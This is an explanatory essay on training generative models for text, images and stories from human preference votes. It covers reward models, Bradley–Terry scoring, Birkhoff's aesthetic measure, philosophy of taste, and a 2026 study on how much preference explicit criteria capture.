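# Training generative models to please people: text, images, music, video and advertising whose quality only human judgement can settle

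## Works that only people can score

A generator is a machine-learning model that produces text, images, music or video. Developers first train it on a large body of existing work, and many then train it further to produce output that people like. How they do this depends on how the output can be judged. Software can check a generated computer program by running it against a set of tests, but there is no such test for choosing between two versions of a book cover, so someone has to show both to people and ask which is better.

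Some tasks can be scored by a formal check, such as whether code passes its tests, a proof is valid or a sum has the right answer. For these tasks, *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, defines the whole training signal as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct answer and −1 if not. Other tasks can be scored by measurement, such as how many minutes a delivery route takes or how many hours a battery lasts. Only people can score short fiction, songs, film clips and pictures. These works are meant to earn appreciation, meaning how much the intended audience values them. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which builds a scoring model for stories, attributes the difficulty to the lack of any ground-truth answer, and researchers commonly call such tasks "non-verifiable". The distinction matters in practice because much of the recent progress in mathematics,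 code and reasoning came from reinforcement learning (training by reward), and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that in those fields a program supplies a reliable reward.

Advertising can be judged by both measured outcomes and human opinion. An advertiser can measure the click-through rate (CTR), which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared, so 20 clicks in 1,000 showings is a CTR of 2%. Each click is also a person's reaction to a picture and a few words, but it may not reveal whether that person likes or trusts the brand, which matters to some advertisers. A panel of viewers could easily prefer the version of an advertisement that gets fewer clicks.

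Judging a single work can also involve both checking it against the request and deciding how good it is. If someone asks for a spaceship with no background, whether the background is missing is almost a yes-or-no question, but whether the ship looks good is a matter of judgement. *RLMR* (2025), on creative writing, uses separate models for these tasks during training. One checks whether a text meets all the explicit constraints in the request, and the other scores the writing.

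### One request, from vote to retrained generator

To train a generative model to please people, developers first have people judge a set of works and record their judgements. The generator produces far more images or stories during training than people could review, so developers use the recorded judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new works. They then train the generator further, using those scores as a guide.

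*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from Arena, a public website. A visitor types a request (one sample prompt in the paper is "cat in red moccasins"), sees two images from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the better one. Each vote adds the request, the winning image and the losing image to the record. Ban and colleagues, who work at Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles, removed careless voters and poor prompts and kept about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models.

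They trained the reward model on this record. They started from an existing model that takes in both text and pictures, and added a final layer that outputs one number for each pair of request and image. Training adjusts the model until images that won their votes tend to get higher numbers than images that lost.

The next step is to train the generator, in this case FLUX.2-dev, an image model with 32 billion parameters. For each request, such as the one for the cat, it draws 24 small, quick versions, and the reward model scores them all. The training step compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the generator to make images like those above average more likely and images like those below average less likely. Each round covers 48 requests, or 1,152 images, and a full run has 150 rounds, so the reward model scores about 173,000 images without a person voting on any of them.

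The reward in this case included a checklist for each request as well as the learned score. Another model answers the checklist from the image (here, presumably, whether there is a cat and whether its moccasins are red). Ban and colleagues added it because they found that a score trained on votes largely fails to detect problems like a missing object.

Finally, visitors to the website compared the retrained generator's images with those of other models and voted, again without knowing which model had made which. The generator's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, with a margin of 13 or 14 points on each figure. These voters came from the same site as those whose votes had trained the reward model. The test is fair if those visitors are the audience, but it doesn't show how someone else, such as a publisher's art director, would have voted.

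A larger record of votes helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Ban and colleagues repeated the exercise with reward models trained on fewer votes and measured how often the retrained generator's image beat the original's. It won 53.7% of the time with 10,000 votes and 60.7% with 100,000. The full record, 56 times larger, raised the win rate by only 3.5 percentage points, to 64.2%. Another model judged the images instead of people, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps should be read with some caution.

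Other developers use similar methods. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the human annotators, reward models and further training used for the image model Qwen-Image-2.0. The model's rating in blind public voting rose from 1,115 to 1,193. For text, the reward model in *RLMR* learned from 200,000 samples, each with a prompt and two responses, of which people had picked the better one.

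### Turning choices into scores

The judgement in most of these cases is a pairwise comparison: which of these two is better? People find this easier than putting fifty images in order, and it doesn't require them to agree on what a seven out of ten means. But the generator's training needs a number for each image, and a heap of choices between pairs is not yet a set of numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every work a score $s$ and ties the scores to the choices by

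$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

With equal scores the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. A larger lead makes a win more likely, but never certain.

| Lead of A over B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

In practice, we work backwards from votes to scores. Suppose 100 people compare two book covers and 62 choose cover A. The lead that makes those votes most probable is the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.49. If all 100 choose A, no finite lead fits best, because a larger one always makes the unanimous result a little more probable. With many covers, we fit all the scores together, which also lets us predict votes on pairs that nobody has compared. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win 88% of the time.

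A reward model uses the same formula but computes the score from the image and the request instead of looking it up in a list, so it can score new images. Training reduces the model's total loss over the recorded votes, where the loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below.

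Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted vote the same, so a score of 3.2 on its own is neither good nor bad. If all 24 cats are dreadful, some will still score above the average, and the training step will favour those. The votes also don't establish how a cat compares with a spaceship, since voters only ever choose between two images for the same request. Ban and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing each cat with the other cats.

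Public leaderboards report Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 1 in the table above corresponds to about 174 points. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points, which implies that voters would prefer the retrained model's image to the original model's about 60% of the time. Qwen-Image-2.0 gained 78 points, which implies about 61%. These are real improvements, but voters would still choose the older model's image in roughly four comparisons out of ten.

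The model assumes, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states, that a preference depends only on the quality of each image by itself, and not on any interaction between the two. Real choices may not fit this assumption. If voters prefer a sketch to a photograph for its charm, the photograph to a painting for its detail, and the painting to the sketch for its colour, then giving each image a single score cannot reproduce all three preferences.

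Annotators can also rate images one at a time instead of choosing between pairs. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairwise choices and another on ratings from 1 to 5 of single images, then trained a generator with each. They judged the images from the generator trained with ratings to be better, and used ratings for their final system. They attribute the difference to the fact that a rating records how good an image is, while a choice records only which of two is better. This is plausible, but their evidence for the comparison is a set of sample images with no count of votes, and the two groups of annotators had somewhat different instructions. It would be premature to conclude that ratings are better in general.

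### Birkhoff's formula

All of this machinery takes people's verdicts as its starting point. An older ambition was to do without them, by writing down what makes a thing beautiful and calculating the answer. The best-known attempt is that of the American mathematician George David Birkhoff, who in his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) proposed

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

where $M$ is the aesthetic measure of an object, $O$ its order and $C$ its complexity. The reasoning was psychological. Taking in an object costs effort, which grows with its complexity, and the harmony or symmetry that one finds there repays the effort.

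Birkhoff defined order and complexity separately for each class of object, and *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) works through his rules for polygons. Complexity is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie. Order is the sum of points for vertical symmetry, balance, rotational symmetry and fit to a horizontal and vertical grid, minus points for unpleasing features such as very small angles. An upright square has four lines and earns 1 point for vertical symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotation and 2 for the grid, so its measure is 6/4, or 1.5. A rectangle gets 1.25, an equilateral triangle 7/6 and a regular six-pointed star 1. Birkhoff himself concluded that no polygon scores higher than the square, and added that such reasoning becomes "a mere game if carried too far".

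Psychologists tested Birkhoff's formula through the 1930s and 1940s by asking volunteers which objects they liked, and Douchová reports that the results were usually negative. *Aesthetic Responses to Exact Fractals Driven by Physical Complexity* likewise lists several studies in which the formula failed to predict people's responses. Douchová cites a defence from a 1968 review by Harold McWhinnie, that these studies measured what people preferred, while Birkhoff wanted a judgement of the object itself. This may be the right reading of Birkhoff, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to please an audience, because they need to predict what people prefer.

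Part of the trouble may be that the formula divides order by complexity, so extra complexity always lowers the value of an object whose order is positive and stays the same. According to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*, Hans Eysenck's tests suggested instead that order and complexity both add to appreciation. *Beauty and structural complexity* (2019) reports a large survey in which people sorted randomly generated abstract images by preference and favoured those of intermediate complexity. A measure of complexity that ignores fine-grained noise predicted their preferences well. The paper suggests that some universal criteria might exist, though random abstract images are very different from book covers.

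In *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) tested Birkhoff's measure on vases, which Birkhoff had treated at length. They drew 25 simple vases that varied in width and in the curve of their sides, and 60 people rated how much they liked each one. The raters largely agreed: one person's ratings correlated on average at 0.64 with the mean of everyone else's. Birkhoff's measure correlated with the mean ratings at only 0.20, too weak to tell from chance with so few vases. It counts exact ratios of 1:1 and 1:2 but ignores near misses, so it took only two different values across the 25 vases. A later version that allows near misses reached 0.48.

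Hübner and Ufken also fitted a new equation to the ratings, using only width, curvature and their interaction. It accounts for 96% of the variation in the mean ratings. This is a much closer fit than Birkhoff's 0.20, probably because they fitted the weights to people's answers, whereas Birkhoff reasoned his out beforehand. But the equation has eight terms for 25 vases and was tested on the same vases used to set its weights, so the 96% probably overstates how well it would predict ratings of other vases. It also applies only to symmetrical vases with S-shaped sides.

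## Why the target can be sampled but not written down

Hübner and Ufken needed people's ratings to write their equation for vases, and nobody has such an equation for short stories or book covers. But publishers have people who can say which of two covers is better, and who could also compare covers that are yet to be designed.

A goal of this sort is an implicit target. The definition has two parts:

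- People can return a verdict on any work, or any pair of works, that someone puts before them.
- Nobody can state, in terms that people understand, a rule that a person without the judges' taste could apply to new works and reach the same verdicts.

Sampling the target means collecting such verdicts one by one, as Arena does with its votes. The definition refers to a person without taste in order to exclude rules such as "choose the more elegant cover", which still require someone to judge which cover is more elegant. Hume noticed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everyone praises elegance in writing and blames affectation, because the words themselves carry praise or blame. But when critics discuss particular books, they turn out to mean different things by those words.

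"The same verdicts" can't be taken strictly either, because judges disagree with each other. A fair standard is that the rule agrees with a judge about as often as another judge does. So a target can be more or less implicit, and it would stop being implicit if someone found a rule that met this standard.

### What an implicit target is not

An implicit target differs from a hidden fact, though the two are easy to confuse. In a story that Hume takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Anyone could check for leather and iron by emptying the barrel, but that could not confirm the men's judgement that the wine was good.

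A noisy measurement has a right answer, which individual readings miss by varying amounts. Hume says that a man with a fever would not insist that his palate could judge flavours. We can ask him again when he is well, or average the answers of many tasters. Votes on book covers are noisy too, and averaging them gives a better estimate of what the audience prefers. But a designer can't work out how to make a third cover from a verdict on two others, even if that verdict never varies.

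A delayed outcome can be learned by waiting. Hume says a bad poet may be fashionable for a while, but only a real genius keeps his reputation, as Homer had for two thousand years. A publisher can find out whether a novel will still be in print in thirty years by waiting, but the wait would probably not produce a rule that picks out good novels.

People's tastes also differ. Hume suggests that a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he thinks neither the young reader nor the old one is at fault. If each of them chooses consistently, each audience has its own implicit target, and a developer has to decide whom to please.

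### Judges agree more than chance allows

The case for calling appreciation an implicit target rests on three claims, all of which need some qualification. First, competent judges agree about new works more often than they would by chance, so there is something to learn. Second, no list of describable features guarantees their verdict, so nobody can write down what they have learned. Third, the reasons people give don't reliably reflect what moved them, so interviewing the judges won't reveal the rule either.

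Hume is the classic source for the view that judgements of taste can agree. He accepts that beauty belongs to the feelings of the person who looks or reads, not to the object. But he rejects the conclusion some philosophers drew from this, that all tastes are equally good, because nobody believes it when two works differ greatly in quality. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume explains this by arguing that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to please people, and that a judge who misses them has some defect. A good judge needs sense, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and what he calls delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

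Hume sets out to find a rule that would reconcile people's sentiments, or "at least, a decision" between them, and he ends with a panel that makes decisions. He believes in rules of art and thinks they are useful for silencing a bad critic. But the rules are generalisations about what has pleased people, and new verdicts override them. If the parts of a poem that critics call faults please people, he says, they cannot be faults.

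Hume gives no figures, but Hübner and Ufken measured agreement among their raters and found a good deal of it. How much judges agree depends heavily on how far apart the works are. If a share $p$ of the audience prefers work A, two people picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If 95% of readers prefer Milton to Ogilby, two readers chosen at random will agree about 90% of the time. If 60% of people prefer one book cover to another, two of them will agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Preferences between two images from a good generator are usually closer to the book cover case. Verdicts that look obvious can also change over time. Hume considered Addison so much better than Bunyan that he thought ranking them as equals was as absurd as ranking Ogilby with Milton, but few readers today would find Addison's superiority obvious.

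People may not even have a settled preference until someone asks. *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that we make up our own goals and preferences much as we make up other people's. If so, there may be no fixed function from works to verdicts that we could find by writing rules or training a model.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and rate how much they liked each. Trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating, some of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered an unrelated questionnaire. On average, ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 among students who gave no reasons and 0.11 among those who did. Wilson and Schooler argue that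 people who must give reasons pick ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, and then adjust their liking to fit.

The same jam can get a different verdict depending on what else the experimenter asks, which supports the worry about made-up preferences. But the untrained students who gave no reasons agreed moderately well with a panel of professionals, which would be very unlikely if they had been inventing answers at random. The verdict seems to depend on both the jam and the conditions of asking, so if those conditions stay fixed there is still something to learn. The jams differed widely in quality, though, which made agreement easier than it would be between two good ones. The students who wrote reasons may also simply have come to like different jams from the experts, which is not a mistake if the aim is to please students.

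*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), an economics lecture, covers a related finding called "coherent arbitrariness". In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, considered whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then made bids. The fifth of students with the highest digits bid $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest bid $16. Yet nearly all the students bid more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The amounts were partly arbitrary but the order was stable, which is more encouraging for methods in which people choose between two options than for methods in which they give a number.

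### No list of features guarantees the verdict

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, distinguished two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes can see that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is serene or lacks balance. He agreed that the serenity depends on the colours and lines, but denied that any description of them could oblige us to call the painting serene.

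He compared words of taste with other words. A shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser. No single ability is essential, but being good at chess or at marshalling evidence always counts towards someone being intelligent, never against, and enough such abilities settle the matter. For "delicate", no list of features is enough. A pale, slim, gently curved vase may be delicate or insipid, because those features are typical of insipid vases too. Regular metre can likewise make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

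Sibley did allow rules that exclude a quality. If a picture consists of a few very pale bars on a pale ground, we can know without seeing it that it isn't garish. He also allowed some marginal positive rules, such as that thinner glassware is more delicate. The vase equation looks like one of these, since it covers a narrow class of objects that vary in only two ways.

In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Kulka thinks Sibley claimed too much. Someone who has never seen Notre-Dame can work out from a description of its pointed arches and flying buttresses that it is Gothic, and a plot summary may be enough to show that a film is tragic. Negative judgements, such as calling a play boring or a face ugly, can also follow rules. Kulka still accepts Sibley's claim for words of praise, such as "beautiful" and "fascinating". If Kulka is right, checklists should be better for catching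 failures than for recognising excellence, and Ban and colleagues used theirs mainly to catch failures.

Sibley was writing about words like "delicate", and he set aside the question of whether a work is good. Applying his argument to which of two covers is better therefore takes an extra step, though an easy one. A cover is often better because it is livelier or better balanced, and if no rule can determine whether it is livelier, no rule can determine whether it is better.

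A trained reward model might seem to show that the target can be written down, since the model is a very long formula. Sibley imagined a similar case, in which a man without taste studies examples, forms generalisations and often says the right thing. He thought the man would only be guessing, and that a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any time. The philosopher Eddy Zemach, whose reply Kulka examines, thought the man would manage perfectly well. Zemach argued that a snob who cannot see delicacy can learn from other cues which objects are delicate, just as a colour-blind physicist can identify red objects by measuring wavelengths.

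Kulka uses the *Mona Lisa* to argue that an almost complete description of a painting doesn't let us judge its quality with near certainty. Suppose we describe the painting as a list of coloured points. Altering the line between her lips would destroy the smile that people admire the picture for, yet more than 99% of the points would stay the same.

This is a good argument against judging pictures by overall resemblance, but I don't think it applies to a formula that gives great weight to the few points around the mouth. Kulka also concedes that a complete description must determine a painting's aesthetic qualities, since one could rebuild the picture from it. A digital image is already a complete description of itself, so the argument doesn't rule out a formula that takes every pixel as input and matches the judges' judgements. Only testing can show whether any existing model does this.

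The remaining claim is about people, which is why the definition includes the words "in terms that people understand". Printing out a network's billions of weights would not help an art director choose a cover or a designer decide what to change. The claim is also a matter of degree, because researchers can measure how much of people's preference a set of written criteria captures.

### Stated reasons are poor reports of what moved people

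Even a patient interviewer may not be able to get the rule out of people who cannot write it down unaided. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave one reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face from thousands without being able to say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes how a cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is falling. For a given lean, the sharpness of the curve should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. So a skill can follow a rule, even a short one, that the people who have the skill have never put into words.

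Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the stronger claim that people often explain their own judgements fluently but wrongly. Someone asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to them, but someone asked why they like a person will give reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argue that these reasons come from a general theory about what makes people likeable, rather than from observing the cause.

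In a well-known study, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an experimenter suggested it.

In another of their studies, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib, or one describing the baby. Removing these passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet readers who had seen a passage tended to say it had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. The first group's explanations were no better than guesses by people who had never read the passage.

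People may not notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who led students to write essays against their own views. The students' views moved towards the positions they had argued, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new views as their old ones.

Stated reasons can still be useful. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to identify the real cause of their reaction when that cause is both noticeable and plausible. For example, a viewer who dislikes a portrait because one hand has six fingers will probably give that as the reason.

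Philosophers and psychologists still dispute the broader conclusion. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts it with the work of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as a rich source of data about thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection, because it tested whether shoppers knew the causes of their decision, while introspection concerns the process of deciding. That may well be right, but a designer who wants to please shoppers needs to know the causes, and the study still suggests that asking shoppers is a poor way to learn them.

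Critics' reasons can also be useful by directing attention. Sibley says that critics point at a dark patch, offer a comparison, ask how a picture would look if the yellow were lighter, repeat themselves and wave their arms. In his example of Bruegel's painting of the fall of Icarus, a critic may point out the tiny figure of Icarus and then the ploughman who carries on working without noticing. Someone who had seen only a landscape may now find the painting moving. Hume likewise thought that many people with a faint perception of beauty could enjoy a fine stroke once somebody pointed it out.

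A critic's remark can help a listener who is looking at the picture, even if the critic is wrong about what caused their own response. But a remark about the small drowning figure in the corner of one painting would make a poor general rule for painters. Good criticism also changes the verdict that a developer might record from the listener, as an author's name or other people's choices can.

### A joke with a perfect explanation

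An expert can explain the joke "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." "Interest" means both curiosity and the money a bank charges on a loan, both meanings fit the sentence, and the listener notices the second a moment after the first. Since this explanation is complete, it seems odd to call funniness implicit.

But an explanation of one joke is not a rule for sorting others. Suppose we made it a rule that the last word must have two meanings and that both must fit. "I used to be a baker, but I couldn't make enough dough" passes. So do "I used to be a tailor, but it wasn't a good fit" and "I used to be a teacher, but I had no class." An audience would not enjoy them all equally, and by the fourth it might be tired of all of them, including the banker joke, although the words of that joke haven't changed.

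The rule does exclude sentences with no second meaning, which is the kind of negative condition Sibley allowed. If an expert found a rule that ranked new puns as the audience did, puns would stop being an implicit target for that audience. Explaining the banker joke to someone who missed it seldom makes them laugh, whereas a critic who points to a vase's outline may help someone see that it is graceful.

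### The 2026 argument over "taste"

In 2026 "taste" became a favourite word in the technology industry. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called it "a new core skill". Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that when anyone can make anything, the big difference is what you choose to make. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Chayka says the industry believes that personal taste is all that matters in the age of AI.

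Even if a generator can produce a hundred book covers in a few minutes, somebody still has to choose one. If they can't put the goal into words, they can't delegate the choice by writing instructions. Tobi Lütke, who co-founded the shopping platform Shopify, described his company as guided by data but comfortable with "the unquantifiable things".

In her August 2026 essay *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen objects that people who invoke taste often fail to explain what it is. She also finds it curious that many of them expect AI to write novels and make feature films, yet seem convinced that it cannot replace taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from the literary criticism in their training data to the ratings that people give their answers. He attributes the talk of taste to industry leaders' anxiety about the loss of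 skilled work.

Nguyen herself thinks people refine their taste by explaining it to one another. She follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who took from Kant the idea that someone making a judgement of taste can try to win others' agreement but cannot compel it. On this view, taste is something people do together, whereas the executives tend to treat it as a personal asset.

Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, shares her suspicion and compares the industry's use of the word "taste" to marketing. But Moussa, an artist, can hardly put his own taste into words. He has struggled to use AI agents for creative work because they need guidance towards a result he would normally discover while making it. Taste as he experiences it is fairly close to what the executives seem to have in mind.

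The two sides are partly talking about different things, since choosing what to make differs from arguing about what one likes. They do conflict over whether machines can take over judgements of taste, and there the executives' inference is weak. *But where does taste come from?* quotes a definition of taste as judging something good or bad "without necessarily being able to explain why". A reward model learns from the verdicts without explanations, so people's inability to explain their taste is no evidence that a machine can't imitate it. Weatherby's point is also limited, because a model trained on millions of ratings may still choose a different cover from the one that Moussa or a particular publisher's readers would choose. The only way to find out is to compare their choices on new covers.

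## How much of taste can be put into explicit criteria

A list of criteria can predict a verdict fairly well even if it can't guarantee it. Researchers can measure how well by writing the best list they can, using it to predict people's choices among new works, and comparing it with a model trained on the choices themselves. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a preprint from Stanford and the University of Toronto. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour.

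The dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which people had already made for their own reasons rather than at the researchers' request. Some came from gatekeepers who accept or reject each submission, such as the committee of an academic conference. Others came from experts who pick a few winners from a pool, or from crowds of readers who vote. Crowds supplied most of the judgements, including about 219 million reactions to news outlets' tweets and another 76 million votes on jokes. Fewer than 6 million are votes on short stories.

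Verdicts collected this way reflect what people do when no researcher is watching. But they also depend on things outside the text, such as what time a story was posted, so a predictor given only the text cannot be expected to get every verdict right.

### Three ways to predict a verdict

The simplest predictor in the study uses only computer programs. A program can check whether a code change makes a failing test pass, but for stories the programs compute rough stand-ins for literary qualities, such as a measure of plot based on paragraph structure and the rise in verb density.

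A richer predictor adds articulated criteria, standards of quality stated in words. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion. For stories, the most useful criteria included whether the rhythm holds when the text is read aloud, whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages, and whether the contrasts of image and tone seem deliberate. Spangher and colleagues drew on 53,413 human-written criteria from online rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They also had language models compare successful and unsuccessful texts and propose new criteria. Another model learned from past verdicts how much weight to give each score. An ordinary rubric, whose author guesses the weights, would probably do worse.

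The last predictor, which I'll call the direct model, is a reward model trained directly on texts and verdicts. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta. Spangher and colleagues trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus the criteria scores, then used whichever predicted better. Choosing the better result makes the direct model look slightly better than it is, although on stories the two versions' results were almost identical.

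They measure each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve). Take one text that received a favourable verdict and one that didn't, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the first a higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The difference between the direct model's AUC and that of the criteria is called the articulability gap, and the difference between the criteria and the programs alone is the verifiability gap. Since anyone can get 0.5 by guessing, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

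$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{direct}} - 0.5}$$

The denominator is only what this particular direct model managed to learn. A better one would make the same criteria look worse.

### Upvotes on Reddit stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers can vote the stories up or down. The task is to predict which stories got many votes. Programs alone reach an AUC of 0.609, where 0.5 is chance. The articulated predictor reaches 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144, so the first eight provide about two thirds of the gain over chance. As criteria are added, the AUC levels off towards an estimated ceiling of 0.668. The direct model reaches 0.792, so the 144 criteria achieve 57% of its gain over chance (0.165/0.292).

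An obvious objection is that a better search would have found better criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate what they missed with a method called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in today's net already carry a tag from yesterday, there are probably few left to find. Likewise, if most of the criteria proposed in the latest round have come up before, the search is nearly exhausted. If $\mu$ is the fraction of the latest proposals that were new and $G$ is the AUC gained so far by searching, their bound on the remaining gain is

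$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For stories, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so further searching should add no more than about 0.009.

This bound proved unreliable. When they stopped their searches early, the later gains stayed within it at 18 of 30 stopping points, though it did better from the third round onwards. They also ran other published methods for finding criteria and added the results to their own list. On stories, this raised the AUC to 0.703, well above the estimated ceiling of 0.668. With the allowance for undiscovered criteria, the new ceiling is 0.712 and the articulated share is 73%. Across thirteen tasks, adding criteria in this way cut the average share left uncaptured from 38% to 21%. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor could quite possibly narrow the gap further.

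Another objection is that the direct model may rely on cues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues for stories, including blank lines, very short paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks, and subtracted from the direct model's scores whatever these cues could predict. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, only 0.025 above the new ceiling for criteria.

That comparison penalises the direct model too much, because the subtraction also removes real quality that happens to go with a cue. A longer story may be better partly because it is longer. Spangher and colleagues prefer to give the criteria predictor all the suspect cues as well, and they find that the direct model's score still adds 0.099. I think this is good evidence of a gap for stories, but its size is uncertain. For other tasks the evidence is weaker. After the subtraction, the direct model stayed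 above the criteria in only three of thirteen tasks. Spangher and colleagues reasonably call the other ten uninformative, so they aren't evidence for or against a gap.

Some other explanations seem less likely. Improving the wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and an ideal judge would add an estimated 0.031 at most. More elaborate ways of combining the scores made almost no difference. The criteria only partly predicted the direct model's scores on stories, with a correlation of 0.53. Adding the unpredicted part of those scores to the criteria predictor raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, so that part contains information about what readers liked.

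None of this establishes that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and Spangher and colleagues are careful not to claim this. They have ruled out several other explanations, but the gap is still defined by what one trained model found that one set of criteria missed.

### Jokes are easier to put into words than stories

The share varies a good deal between tasks. These figures use the criteria from the study's own search, without those added from other methods.

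| Verdict to predict | Programs | With criteria | Direct model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Answer accepted on Stack Overflow (coding) | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Upvotes for a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Paper chosen for a conference spotlight or talk | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
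| Upvotes for a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues estimate that explicit criteria capture 85% or more of what can be predicted about human judgements in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Single tasks can fall well outside their field's range. In coding, the figure is only 72% for whether a project accepts a proposed change. In mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the person who asked a question would accept, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument did noticeably better.

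They had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, so the result for jokes surprised them. The two strongest criteria were whether people would want to share the joke, with an AUC of 0.613 by itself, and whether it used misdirection followed by a reveal, with 0.607. The second is roughly the explanation of the banker joke, turned into a criterion that a language model can apply to any joke.

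I'm not sure the second should count as a criterion. Asking whether people would share a joke is close to asking whether they would like it, and someone with no sense of humour couldn't answer. The language model can guess fairly well because it was trained on many jokes and people's reactions to them. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what can be articulated depends on who applies the words. But a target is just as implicit if its criteria take taste to apply, so the shares they report are probably too high. Programs are a stricter test because they have no taste, and they capture 52% of the predictable preference for jokes and 37% for stories.

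### Experts' choices and crowds' votes

Across the study, experts' selections were the easiest to put into explicit criteria and crowds' votes the hardest, with gatekeepers' verdicts in between. Academic papers show the same order, though the differences are small. Criteria capture 64% of what can be predicted about spotlights (experts), 61% about acceptance (gatekeepers) and 58% about citations (crowds).

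Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and that change too often for anyone to write them down. In support, they found that gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks.

They also mention a simpler explanation: people who select winners have to defend their choices and so favour qualities they can state. The jam experiment makes this plausible, since students who had to give reasons ended up liking different jams. If prize juries do this, the criteria predict their choices well because the juries have restricted themselves to what they can explain. The criteria would then be of little help to a publisher who wants to please readers.

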